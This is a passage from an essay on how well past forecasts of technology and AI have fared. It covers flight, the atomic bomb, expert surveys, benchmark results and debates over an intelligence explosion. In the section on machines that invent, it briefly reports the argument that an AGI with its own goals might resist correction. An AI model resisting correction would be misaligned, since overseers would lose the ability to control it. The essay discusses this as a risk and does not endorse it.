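Nuclear weapons made the most spectacular jump. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as 2,600 times its weight in TNT, while the best chemical explosives are less than twice as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts estimated that at the earlier rate of improvement, getting that far would have taken around seven thousand years. But it found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because the first bombs were extremely expensive. Whether a technology appears to advance suddenly can therefore depend on whether its performance is measured against weight or cost.

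The Wright brothers' first flight is not among the ten. Their machine was slower than an express train and flew less than a thousand feet, so it set no record on any existing measure of transport. Flight joined the list in 1919, when two British airmen crossed the Atlantic in a converted bomber in about 16 hours, compared with more than four days for the fastest liners. By then, engineers had spent sixteen years improving the aeroplane step by step. The dismissals of 1901 and 1903 were about whether people could fly at all, and the Wrights settled that question long before a graph of travel speeds would have.

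In 2022 Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts described three patterns he had noticed in major advances, though he did not claim to have tested them rigorously. The first version of a new technology is usually of little practical value, progress often speeds up after the breakthrough, and the breakthrough tends to come while scientists are still working out the theory. The aeroplane fits all three. The Wrights had to correct the published tables of air pressure, and a good mathematical theory of wings came only after aircraft were in regular use. The atomic bomb does not fit the first pattern, because the first one dropped in war destroyed a city. It also fits the third poorly, since physicists had worked out most of the theory before anyone built a bomb.

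Korzekwa's first pattern helps explain why "no use" dismissals are tempting. Critics who judged the aeroplane by the machines of 1904, or the computer by those of 1946, were often right about those machines. If AGI arrives in the same way, its first version may be too slow, costly or unreliable for most work, and people who call it useless could be right for some years.

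## How forecasts about AI have fared

AI researchers have made forecasts with specific dates since the 1950s, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Most of the early ones were far too optimistic. In the past few years, most forecasters have underestimated progress, at least on the things they could measure, but that doesn't tell us how good their forecasts of AGI are.

### What the founders promised

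Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

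In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime codes with Turing, guessed that if anyone built a really useful artificial brain in the next hundred years, it would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years, which was fifteen years later than his earlier central date of 1979.

In a separate study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) read many of these forecasts in their original context. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how much there was. Simon, for example, followed his forecast by saying that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings, some kinds of unusual problems, or dealing with others face to face. He may therefore not have been predicting AGI.

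The most extravagant forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could explore the moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Anyone citing failed forecasts therefore needs to check the quotations, including dismissive ones such as the "five computers" remark still attributed to Watson.

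A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. Of those surveyed, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The first group was wrong by 1992, and the second group's period ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. The third and largest group was right, though its forecast is rarely quoted.

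Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Ken Olsen's company, DEC, used one to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 the system was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year. People who say that AI has disappointed twice before are lumping together a failed forecast of AGI and a commercial boom whose promoters promised much less.

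### Dreyfus and Lighthill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most substantial early criticism of AI. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he compared the field to alchemy. He argued that skilled people, such as experienced drivers and chess players, see what matters without following explicit rules or running through the alternatives. He thought this ability came from having a body and living among other people. He expected programs built on explicit rules to do well on simplified problems and then stall.

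Most of the early methods Dreyfus criticized did stall. In 1965 he also pointed out that no chess program could play even at amateur level, but one beat him two years later. Today's AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, which fits his criticism of the early methods. But they have no bodies and run on digital computers, and he doubted that such machines could get nearly so far. Like Rutherford in 1933, he was right about the methods he knew but too quick to assume there were no others.

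Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time, but isn't confident of it. His caution is sensible, given hindsight bias.

The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for a British research council in 1973. He blamed much of the disappointment with the field on the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. If a chess player has about 30 moves to choose from each turn, a program that looks eight moves ahead, four by each side, faces 30⁸ sequences, or about 656 billion. Lighthill was right that no computer could deal with the real world by searching through possibilities this way.

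Programmers found ways to search less. A chess program can skip any line of play that its opponent would never allow, and in the best case this cuts the 656 billion sequences to about 1.6 million. Later programs learned from experience which moves were worth considering. The explosion was an obstacle to the methods of 1973, but not a permanent limit on what machines could do.

The British government used Lighthill's report to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities, which must have slowed progress in Britain. A sceptic who advises a government can help to make his own forecast come true, as Moore did with his forecast about chips.

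### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast. The experts disagreed widely with one another, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed.

Repeating "twenty years" is not an error in itself, as the die-rolling example showed. But people who said it in 1960 were about as far off as Bhabha was about fusion, so they were probably overconfident too.

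Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that AI forecasters expect the machines to arrive just in time to save them from dying. If it were true, the predicted dates would cluster shortly before each forecaster's expected death, but Armstrong and Sotala found no such cluster. Wishful thinking may still influence forecasts in other ways, but a sceptic can't use the joke to dismiss an argument for an early date.

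The 95 predictions are also less independent than they look. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a similar collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Forecasters who talk to one another tend to give similar dates, so agreement among them is weak evidence.

### 121 years or 44

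Surveys reach a wider range of researchers, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. For a survey published in 2017, Katja Grace and her colleagues questioned 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading AI conferences. They asked some when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave this an even chance within 121 years. They asked others when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast was 44 years.

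A machine that can do every task can do the tasks that make up every job, so the forecasts for all tasks and all occupations should be close. Yudkowsky takes the 77-year gap between them as a sign that the researchers gave respectable-sounding answers without a real estimate behind them. The order of the questions may instead explain the gap. Before the researchers who were asked about occupations gave a date for all of them, they had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated, and then a job they expected to hold out especially long. After giving late dates for those, they may have felt obliged to put "all occupations" later still.

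Neither number is very reliable. When the group repeated the survey in 2023 with several times as many researchers, the forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

Even a single headline date depends on how analysts process the survey answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each researcher gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so an analyst must fit a curve to each researcher's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 10% and 5%. The average is 35%, but the median is 10%, and either could appear in a headline as the experts' view.

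The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem with LEAP, its three-year panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. In one question, respondents predicted how the panel would later judge the pace of AI progress, but the first report treated their answers as ordinary probabilities. The institute corrected this after readers complained, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

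### The least impressive impossible thing

Shortly before writing his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky heard a panel of eminent AI researchers at a conference mostly agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers.

One answer was a robot that puts away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences where working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. For example, in "The lorry couldn't pass under the bridge because it was too low", "it" means the bridge, but if you change "low" to "tall", "it" means the lorry. Guessing gets half of them right, and the best programs at the time scored between 50 and 60%.

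Both predictions held for the two years. The best Winograd scores were still around 70% at the start of 2019, but programs reached 90% later that year. Progress on the dishwasher task took much longer. By 2025 robot makers were publishing videos of humanoid robots handling dishes, but a video from a prepared kitchen is poor evidence that a robot could do the job reliably in anyone's home.

Yudkowsky concludes that the panel had no working model of future progress, because people who can say what will be impossible in ten years should easily be able to say what will be impossible in two. That is a fair challenge, but the silence is weaker evidence than he suggests. Anyone could have named something clearly out of reach, such as running a hospital. He had asked for the *least* impressive example, which requires knowing exactly how much two years of research might achieve. The two researchers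 who tried got it right, although AI succeeded at Winograd schemas, which one of them had chosen, only months after the two years ended.

### Superforecasters and experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate change. Others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political and economic events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. The table shows the chance each group had given to what happened in AI.

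| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended mainly on how quickly language models improved, so it is safer to treat them as one test, which favours the experts by roughly three to one. Multiplying the four ratios together would give odds of about 65 to 1 that the experts were the better guides, but only if the results were independent.

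The experts may simply have been more optimistic about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the experts by more. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

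### Eighteen months of surprises

Todd compares forecasts of AI progress with what happened up to October 2026. Some of his figures concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro contains competitive programming problems. The time horizon in the table is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

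| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
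| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd had expected more of AI than most people did, but he still gave it only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy".

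Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he hedged between the old pace and the new one when he should have trusted the new one. He also thought about gains in percentage points instead of doublings. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects the same gain in the next interval will fall far behind within a few doublings.

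ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules players must work out for themselves, is a recent example of such a jump. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored under 1%, so a critic could truthfully have said that AI failed at games anybody could play. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% by November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

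In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says that was probably true at the time, but a year later he thought the models were close. People who simply extended the trend did better. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) recalls that they had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

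### Forecasts that came too soon

Company leaders and some enthusiasts have still expected too much. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five and marked four wrong, including Geoffrey Hinton's claim that radiologists would soon be obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, came true. The list is hand-picked, but it shows that people continued to make overconfident forecasts after Simon.

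Recent forecasts have often missed by less than earlier ones did. Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, was unusually aggressive. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that progress on its numerical measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they later raised to 75%. For instance, they had expected a score of 85% on a test of software repairs by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%.

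Confident sceptics have done badly too. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, scores predictions by the AI sceptic he has seen cited most. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025, and Alphabet's and Microsoft's businesses were not dying either. Earlier collections lacked scored dismissals like these, but these come from a single critic and mostly concern company finances, so they provide little evidence about researchers who doubt that present methods will lead to AGI.

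### Do benchmark results support forecasts of AGI?

Early AI scientists thought that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue mastered chess but could do almost nothing else. Yudkowsky concludes that the first impressive tasks machines master tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Even if Simon's ten-year forecast for chess had come true, that success, though impressive, would have been a very poor reason to believe his forecast that machines would be able to do all human work.

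An example with invented numbers shows how much a benchmark result should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance. Suppose also that AI has a 95% chance of passing a hard new benchmark this year if AGI is that close, and a 50% chance if it isn't. A pass should then raise the forecast from 20% to 32%, while a failure would have cut it to about 2%. Recent results have therefore done more to remove an argument against early AGI than to supply one for it. Further passes add less if they come from tests of the same abilities.

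The tournament data also give little reason to trust people's AGI forecasts just because they did well on shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views on long-term risks. One question that can't be scored yet is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. AI forecasters don't solve the problem either. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now match the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how the AIs' skill declines on less traditional ones.

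The research group Epoch AI has tried to measure the gap between how AI performs on benchmarks and on real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons for this gap. Test designers often set a benchmark's difficulty just above what earlier AI could do, without reference to human ability. They prefer tasks whose answers are easy to mark. Developers sometimes train models specifically for the test. Epoch therefore gave models its own everyday work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as it would an employee's.

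In October the leading models earned 65% of the marks on average. The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models had met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

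Fable 5.2's shortcomings are good evidence against the claim that AI can already replace a researcher, but weak evidence about when it will. Concluding from them that AGI is far off repeats the mistake Yudkowsky described, judging how distant a technology is by what current tools can do. An Epoch researcher who tried to automate his own job in February found that AI failed every task, but he still expected this to change by the end of the decade.

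Other doubts concern what AGI would have to do. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" AGI, but his definition covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. Even on those tasks, he finds the model "jagged", at expert level in some parts and well below human ability in others. His definition leaves out physical work and most jobs, which also involve dealing with people. Rodney Brooks doubts that robots will become dexterous by learning from videos, since videos don't record touch. Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training examples. His wrong forecast about mathematics doesn't refute this, because a proof can be checked before anyone relies on it, while most decisions at work can't.

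Todd reports that AI has had no large effect on total output or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters expected. This is weak evidence about its later effects, as it would have been for steam power in 1800.

### Insiders and outsiders

Yudkowsky argued that outsiders lag behind the best-informed people in a field. AI companies now provide a test of this, because they withhold their strongest models for a time. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely.

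If so, an outsider who judges AI by the models on sale is judging an earlier stage of the technology, much as physicists outside the wartime bomb project were. The report doesn't establish how long the lag is. A lag of a few months, or even a year, could explain why the next model surprised an outsider, but not why one person expects AGI in 2027 and another in 2060. Fermi also had a greater advantage in 1942, because he could see how to finish the reactor, while an employee can know that an unreleased model is alarmingly capable without knowing what AGI still requires.

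*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) shows how much inside information can change a forecast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

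The full-time AI forecasters now think it likely that by the end of 2027, AI systems will be such good researchers that a company would choose them over the best human team working without AI. In August, even the most bullish of these forecasters gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029. Most outsiders were probably even further behind. But METR's estimate of how much progress has sped up is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The forecast moved by more than a year because of this one estimate, so the next estimate could move it back.

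Todd's ranking also seems to favour insiders. The public and superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders came closest. Knowing the work closely would explain that order, but so would optimism, because company leaders have reasons to promise rapid progress and will be right whenever progress is rapid. The early history of AI helps to separate the two explanations. In the 1960s, Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone, but an outsider who ignored them would have made a more accurate forecast.

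## Whether AGI differs in kind from earlier technologies

Past technologies are a guide to AGI only if AGI resembles them, and there are four main views on whether it does. Some say AGI would be too different to compare, because it would automate invention itself and might act on its own goals. Others see it as the next in a series that includes farming and industry. A third group expects a normal technology that spreads only as fast as institutions can absorb it, as electricity did. A fourth thinks nobody can forecast AGI the way engineers forecast the Moon landings, because nobody has a theory of what is missing.

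### A machine that invents

I. J. Good guessed wrong about when AI would arrive, but he is better remembered for an argument he published in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he argued that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

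An aeroplane cannot design a better aeroplane. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people have still done most of the thinking. If machines did that thinking too, the supply of researchers would no longer depend on how many people are born and trained, because a company can copy a program.

In a 1993 paper for NASA, Vinge argued, as Fisher and Severini describe it, that the first to build such machines would gain so much that people would stop at nothing to get there. Yudkowsky stresses that an AGI with goals of its own might resist anyone who tried to correct it, whereas an aeroplane goes where its pilot decides. A forecaster would then have to predict the machine's choices as well as its owners'. The Wright brothers could crash a glider and try again, but Yudkowsky doubts that people would get a second try with AGI.

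Good showed that a better machine could design a better machine, but not how much better. The size of the improvement matters because research also gets harder. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that research productivity, the progress that a fixed amount of research produces, halves about every 13 years. If we call the progress made in those 13 years one step, each step needs twice as much research as the one before. If machines do all the research, and each step multiplies the amount they can do per year by m, then each step takes 2/m times as long as the previous one.

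- If m is 3, the steps take 13, 8.7 and 5.8 years, and infinitely many fit into 39 years.
- If m is 1.5, the steps take 13, 17 and 23 years, and progress slows down.

On Bloom's average figure, an explosion therefore requires m to stay above 2, but Good's reasoning only implies that m is above 1. Chips are a discouraging example, since Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of components on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, even though today's researchers have far better computers.

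### The next in a series

Hanson and Karnofsky accept that AGI would speed up invention, but they don't think this would be new. Population and technology once sped up each other's growth. Karnofsky thinks AGI would restart that loop, because a richer economy could pay for more machine researchers even though richer families have fewer children. Hanson expects the new growth mode to spread through the whole economy, as farming and industry did, without a single project getting far ahead of everyone else.

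Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, takes the series much further back in *Evolutionary Transition*. He starts from two biologists' 1995 list of eight major transitions, from the first replicating molecules to human language. In each one, small units joined into a larger whole and could then reproduce only as part of it, divided up the work, and gained a new way to store information. He adds farming, cities and industry, and thinks AI may be another transition, "both new and familiar". He suggests that the transitions come faster and faster because each one produces better learners.

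How fast the transitions seem to speed up depends largely on which ones are chosen. The biologists' list ended with language, and adding several events from the past twelve thousand years makes the acceleration look much steeper. Hanson's series avoids that problem by measuring growth, but it contains only two economic transitions since the hunting era, too few to support much of a prediction about a third. The view is more persuasive as an explanation of why AGI could matter so much than as a way to predict when it will arrive.

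### A normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the opposing case in a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish three stages: building capable models, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to change around those products. The last stage is slow, and they argue that building models faster does little to speed it up.

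When factory owners first adopted electricity, they replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when a small motor on each machine let them rearrange the whole factory. A hospital that adopts AI likewise has to satisfy regulators and insurers, retrain its staff and find out where the system fails.

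AI's effect on productivity could be small. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would profitably take over, about 4.6%, by the saving in their cost, about 14.4%. The calculation assumes that AI mainly does existing tasks more cheaply. Darwin and Hartree made much the same assumption about computers when they thought a few would be enough for Britain.

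Acemoglu also argued that AI would struggle to outdo people at tasks with no clear measure of success. In a passage that Fisher and Severini quote, he reasons that a program without good information about the desired outcome has to learn from what people do in similar situations, so it will not do better than they do. AI's recent success in mathematics doesn't refute this, because a program can check whether a proof is right. His argument is a stronger objection to early automation of management than to early automation of research.

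The normal-technology view is weakest when applied to the AI industry. Hospitals and schools can slow the spread of AI through medicine and teaching, but they can't stop an AI company from using its newest model the day it is ready. AI could therefore spread slowly through most of the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, while AI laboratories use it to design ever better AI, as Good predicted.

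### Apollo without a theory

Evans, who had compared the Wright Flyer with the rocket belt, compares AGI with the Apollo programme in *Ways to think about AGI* (2024). Apollo's engineers had theories of gravity and rocket engines, and knew why the rocket went up and how far away the Moon was. With AGI, Evans writes, "we don't know how far away the moon is". Researchers can see large language models improving, but nobody knows why they work so well, how much better they can get or how good they would have to be to reach AGI.

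He concludes that experts who call AGI near or far are reporting an intuition, and that averaging many intuitions doesn't produce knowledge. He also rejects the argument from past dismissals. He says the fact that leading scientists were wrong before "absolutely does not tell us they're wrong now", though he thinks it should make people hesitate.

Evans's argument supports wide uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, not a late date. He grants that researchers may be at a stage like Galileo's, when useful observations came before the theory, and when he asks whether language models will reach AGI, he answers "Maybe, yes!" The Wright brothers had measurements of small wings but no good theory of why those wings produced lift, so a forecaster who waited for the theory would have expected powered flight years too late.

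### Five features compared

The table sets AGI beside the four machines that people deliberately set out to build.

| | Existence proof | Governing theory | Clear moment of success | Deliberate pursuit | Feedback into research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Birds, at birds' weights | Partial, with unreliable tables | Yes, 1903 | Yes, by small private teams | Little |
| Atomic bomb | Stars, for nuclear energy only | None for fission until 1939, then good | Yes, 1945 | Only after fission, by governments | Little |
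| Spaceflight | None for a vehicle | Complete by 1903 | Yes, 1957 and 1969 | Yes, by amateurs, then governments | Some, mainly in astronomy |
| Computers | People who calculate | Good by 1936 | For the first machine, but not for wide usefulness | Yes | Strong, through chip design and simulation |
| AGI | The human brain | None for what is missing | Disputed | Yes, by rich companies | Possibly the strongest of all |

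An example from nature is evidence against the claim that a machine is impossible, but it can't be used to predict when the machine will be built, since birds were flying for more than a hundred million years before the Wrights. It also shows only that nature can do something, not that a machine can. Newcomb accepted that birds fly but doubted that a heavier machine could carry a man. Philosophers such as John Searle similarly accept that brains think but doubt that a computer could.

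If a technology has a governing theory, forecasters can use that theory to work out how much progress is still needed. Campbell's estimate of a Moon rocket's launch weight was a million times too high, but other people could find his mistake by checking his assumptions. Nobody can check an AGI forecast that way, because AGI has no such theory.

Without a clear moment of success, two people looking at the same machine can score the same forecast differently. Agüera y Arcas thinks AI became general when developers began training large language models, and finds arguments over the exact threshold close to absurd. Evans suspects that people will say some future system is just software.

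Deliberate pursuit raises the yearly chance of success and gives forecasters quantities to track, such as money or staff. It can also make a forecast come true. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

A technology's ability to speed up its own improvement matters mostly after the first version exists. The first aeroplane sped up the design of the second only through what its builders learned. An early AGI that did useful research could shorten the wait for a better one, so the long period after its invention when the aeroplane had no practical use may be a poor guide to how quickly AGI would improve.

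On these five features, AGI looks most like flight around 1900 before it arrives and most like the computer afterwards. It differs most clearly from the other three machines in having no definite moment of success, which makes forecasts about AGI harder to score than to argue for or against.

### Birds, brains and engines

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo uses flight to argue against a common reason for thinking that transformative AI is far off, which is that the brain does many things that nobody understands and that took evolution a very long time to produce. He imagines two people arguing about flying machines in the late 1800s. One predicts success within a few years of engines matching the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. The other objects that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, which was true but did not prevent the aeroplane.

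Kokotajlo argues that evolution produces complicated, efficient designs even when a crude one would work. A bigger brain uses more energy and makes birth harder, so evolution favors intricate designs that keep it small. Engineers can build something larger and more wasteful. The brain would therefore look just as mysterious even if a simple neural network ten times its size could match it, so its mystery is almost no evidence about how hard AGI will be to build.

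Kokotajlo then wrote that a sound objection must show that AGI requires some property of the brain that researchers won't work out soon after they can build networks large enough and train them for long enough. His best candidate was learning from few examples. People need far fewer examples than AI does, and a program can't learn to run a company by failing at it a million times. He thought this could become a good argument, but suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible one about energy efficiency or steering.

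To test the comparison, he had an assistant plot the power-to-weight ratios of old engines. The Wrights flew at about the time engines matched the ratio of bird muscle, as he had guessed before seeing the data. He concludes that the first flight came in that decade because engines had improved, and that the Wrights were the ones to make it because of their insight and experiments.

The argument about mystery is strong, and anyone who thinks AGI is distant should be able to answer it. The graph is much weaker evidence, as Kokotajlo says, because it covers only one invention. More power makes a working design easier to find, but inventors still have to find it. Langley's 1903 engine had about four times the power of the Wrights', and his aircraft still crashed into the river.

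It is also hard to say when AI reaches the equivalent milestone, a network as big as a human brain that has trained for as long as a human lifetime. If a brain performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common but very uncertain estimate, it performs about 10²⁴ in thirty years (10⁹ seconds). The largest training runs had passed that total by 2023, but the networks still had far fewer connections than a brain, and Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined. His prediction that success should follow within a few years can't be scored until someone decides which measure to use.

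### Past cases or the mechanism

Kokotajlo reasoned about why engines mattered and then checked a past case. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued over whether to start with that kind of reasoning or with past cases, on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and in a public debate in 2011.

Predictions of a sudden leap in AI depend on abstract ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement", and Hanson thought people should test such ideas on past events they understand before applying them to one that nobody has seen. In the transitions he studied, farmers and manufacturers copied one another, and no single village or firm overtook the rest of the world. He expected AI to advance through many improvements, which rival developers would buy, copy or rediscover.

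Yudkowsky replied that past cases are informative only if the same causes are at work. Natural selection produced brains, and brains produced tools, but no brain ever redesigned itself to be better at designing brains. Someone who had watched evolution for a billion years would not have known how fast human culture would develop. Once a machine can improve the process that improves it, the old rates of growth need not apply. He called his method a weak inside view, meaning rough reasoning from causes, which might support a prediction that change will be fast but not a prediction of its date. He thought one project could pull ahead before its rivals had time to copy it.

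*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* asks what physical argument lay behind Fermi's reply of "Nuts!" to the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. It suggests that he had none and that the idea just felt crazy to him, and it adds that reality is not arranged to prevent events with large consequences. That is a good reason to ask doubters for a mechanism. But Szilard, who had a mechanism, could not use it to predict when someone would find the right element, and he gave up a few weeks before the news of fission reached him.

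Hanson's method also requires judgement about which past cases to choose and how to count them. Counting the same two economic transformations by doublings of output instead of by years raised the estimated chance of another about four-thousandfold.

Events since 2008 have not clearly favoured either man. In 2017 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view. The program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and within three days it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Go is an easy case, though, because a program can play millions of games without waiting for anything outside the computer. Since then several rival companies have advanced more or less together by spending enormous sums on computing power, which is closer to what Hanson expected. But one general method, training large neural networks, has worked for mathematics, programming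 and conversation, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than a collection of specialised tools would.

### Does faster research mean faster change?

Much of the dispute is about how long the rest of the world delays AI. Several large studies measured this delay for the first time in 2026 and found that it varies greatly by field.

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics and theoretical physics. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to do a calculation that seemed out of reach in his former branch of physics. Anthropic's Claude did it within a month. That September, AI also solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, explains that biology has lagged because testing a prediction about a protein requires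 someone to make the protein and try it in a living system, whereas a proof can be checked using formal rules alone.

In the survey Hall reports, by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) in *AI in Science*, 637 scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that allows at most 18% more research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. These figures are self-reported, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have attracted heavy users of AI.

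Software needs no laboratory, so it is a harder test for the bottleneck argument. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, ending with agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to accept some changes, and a release is a version for people to use.

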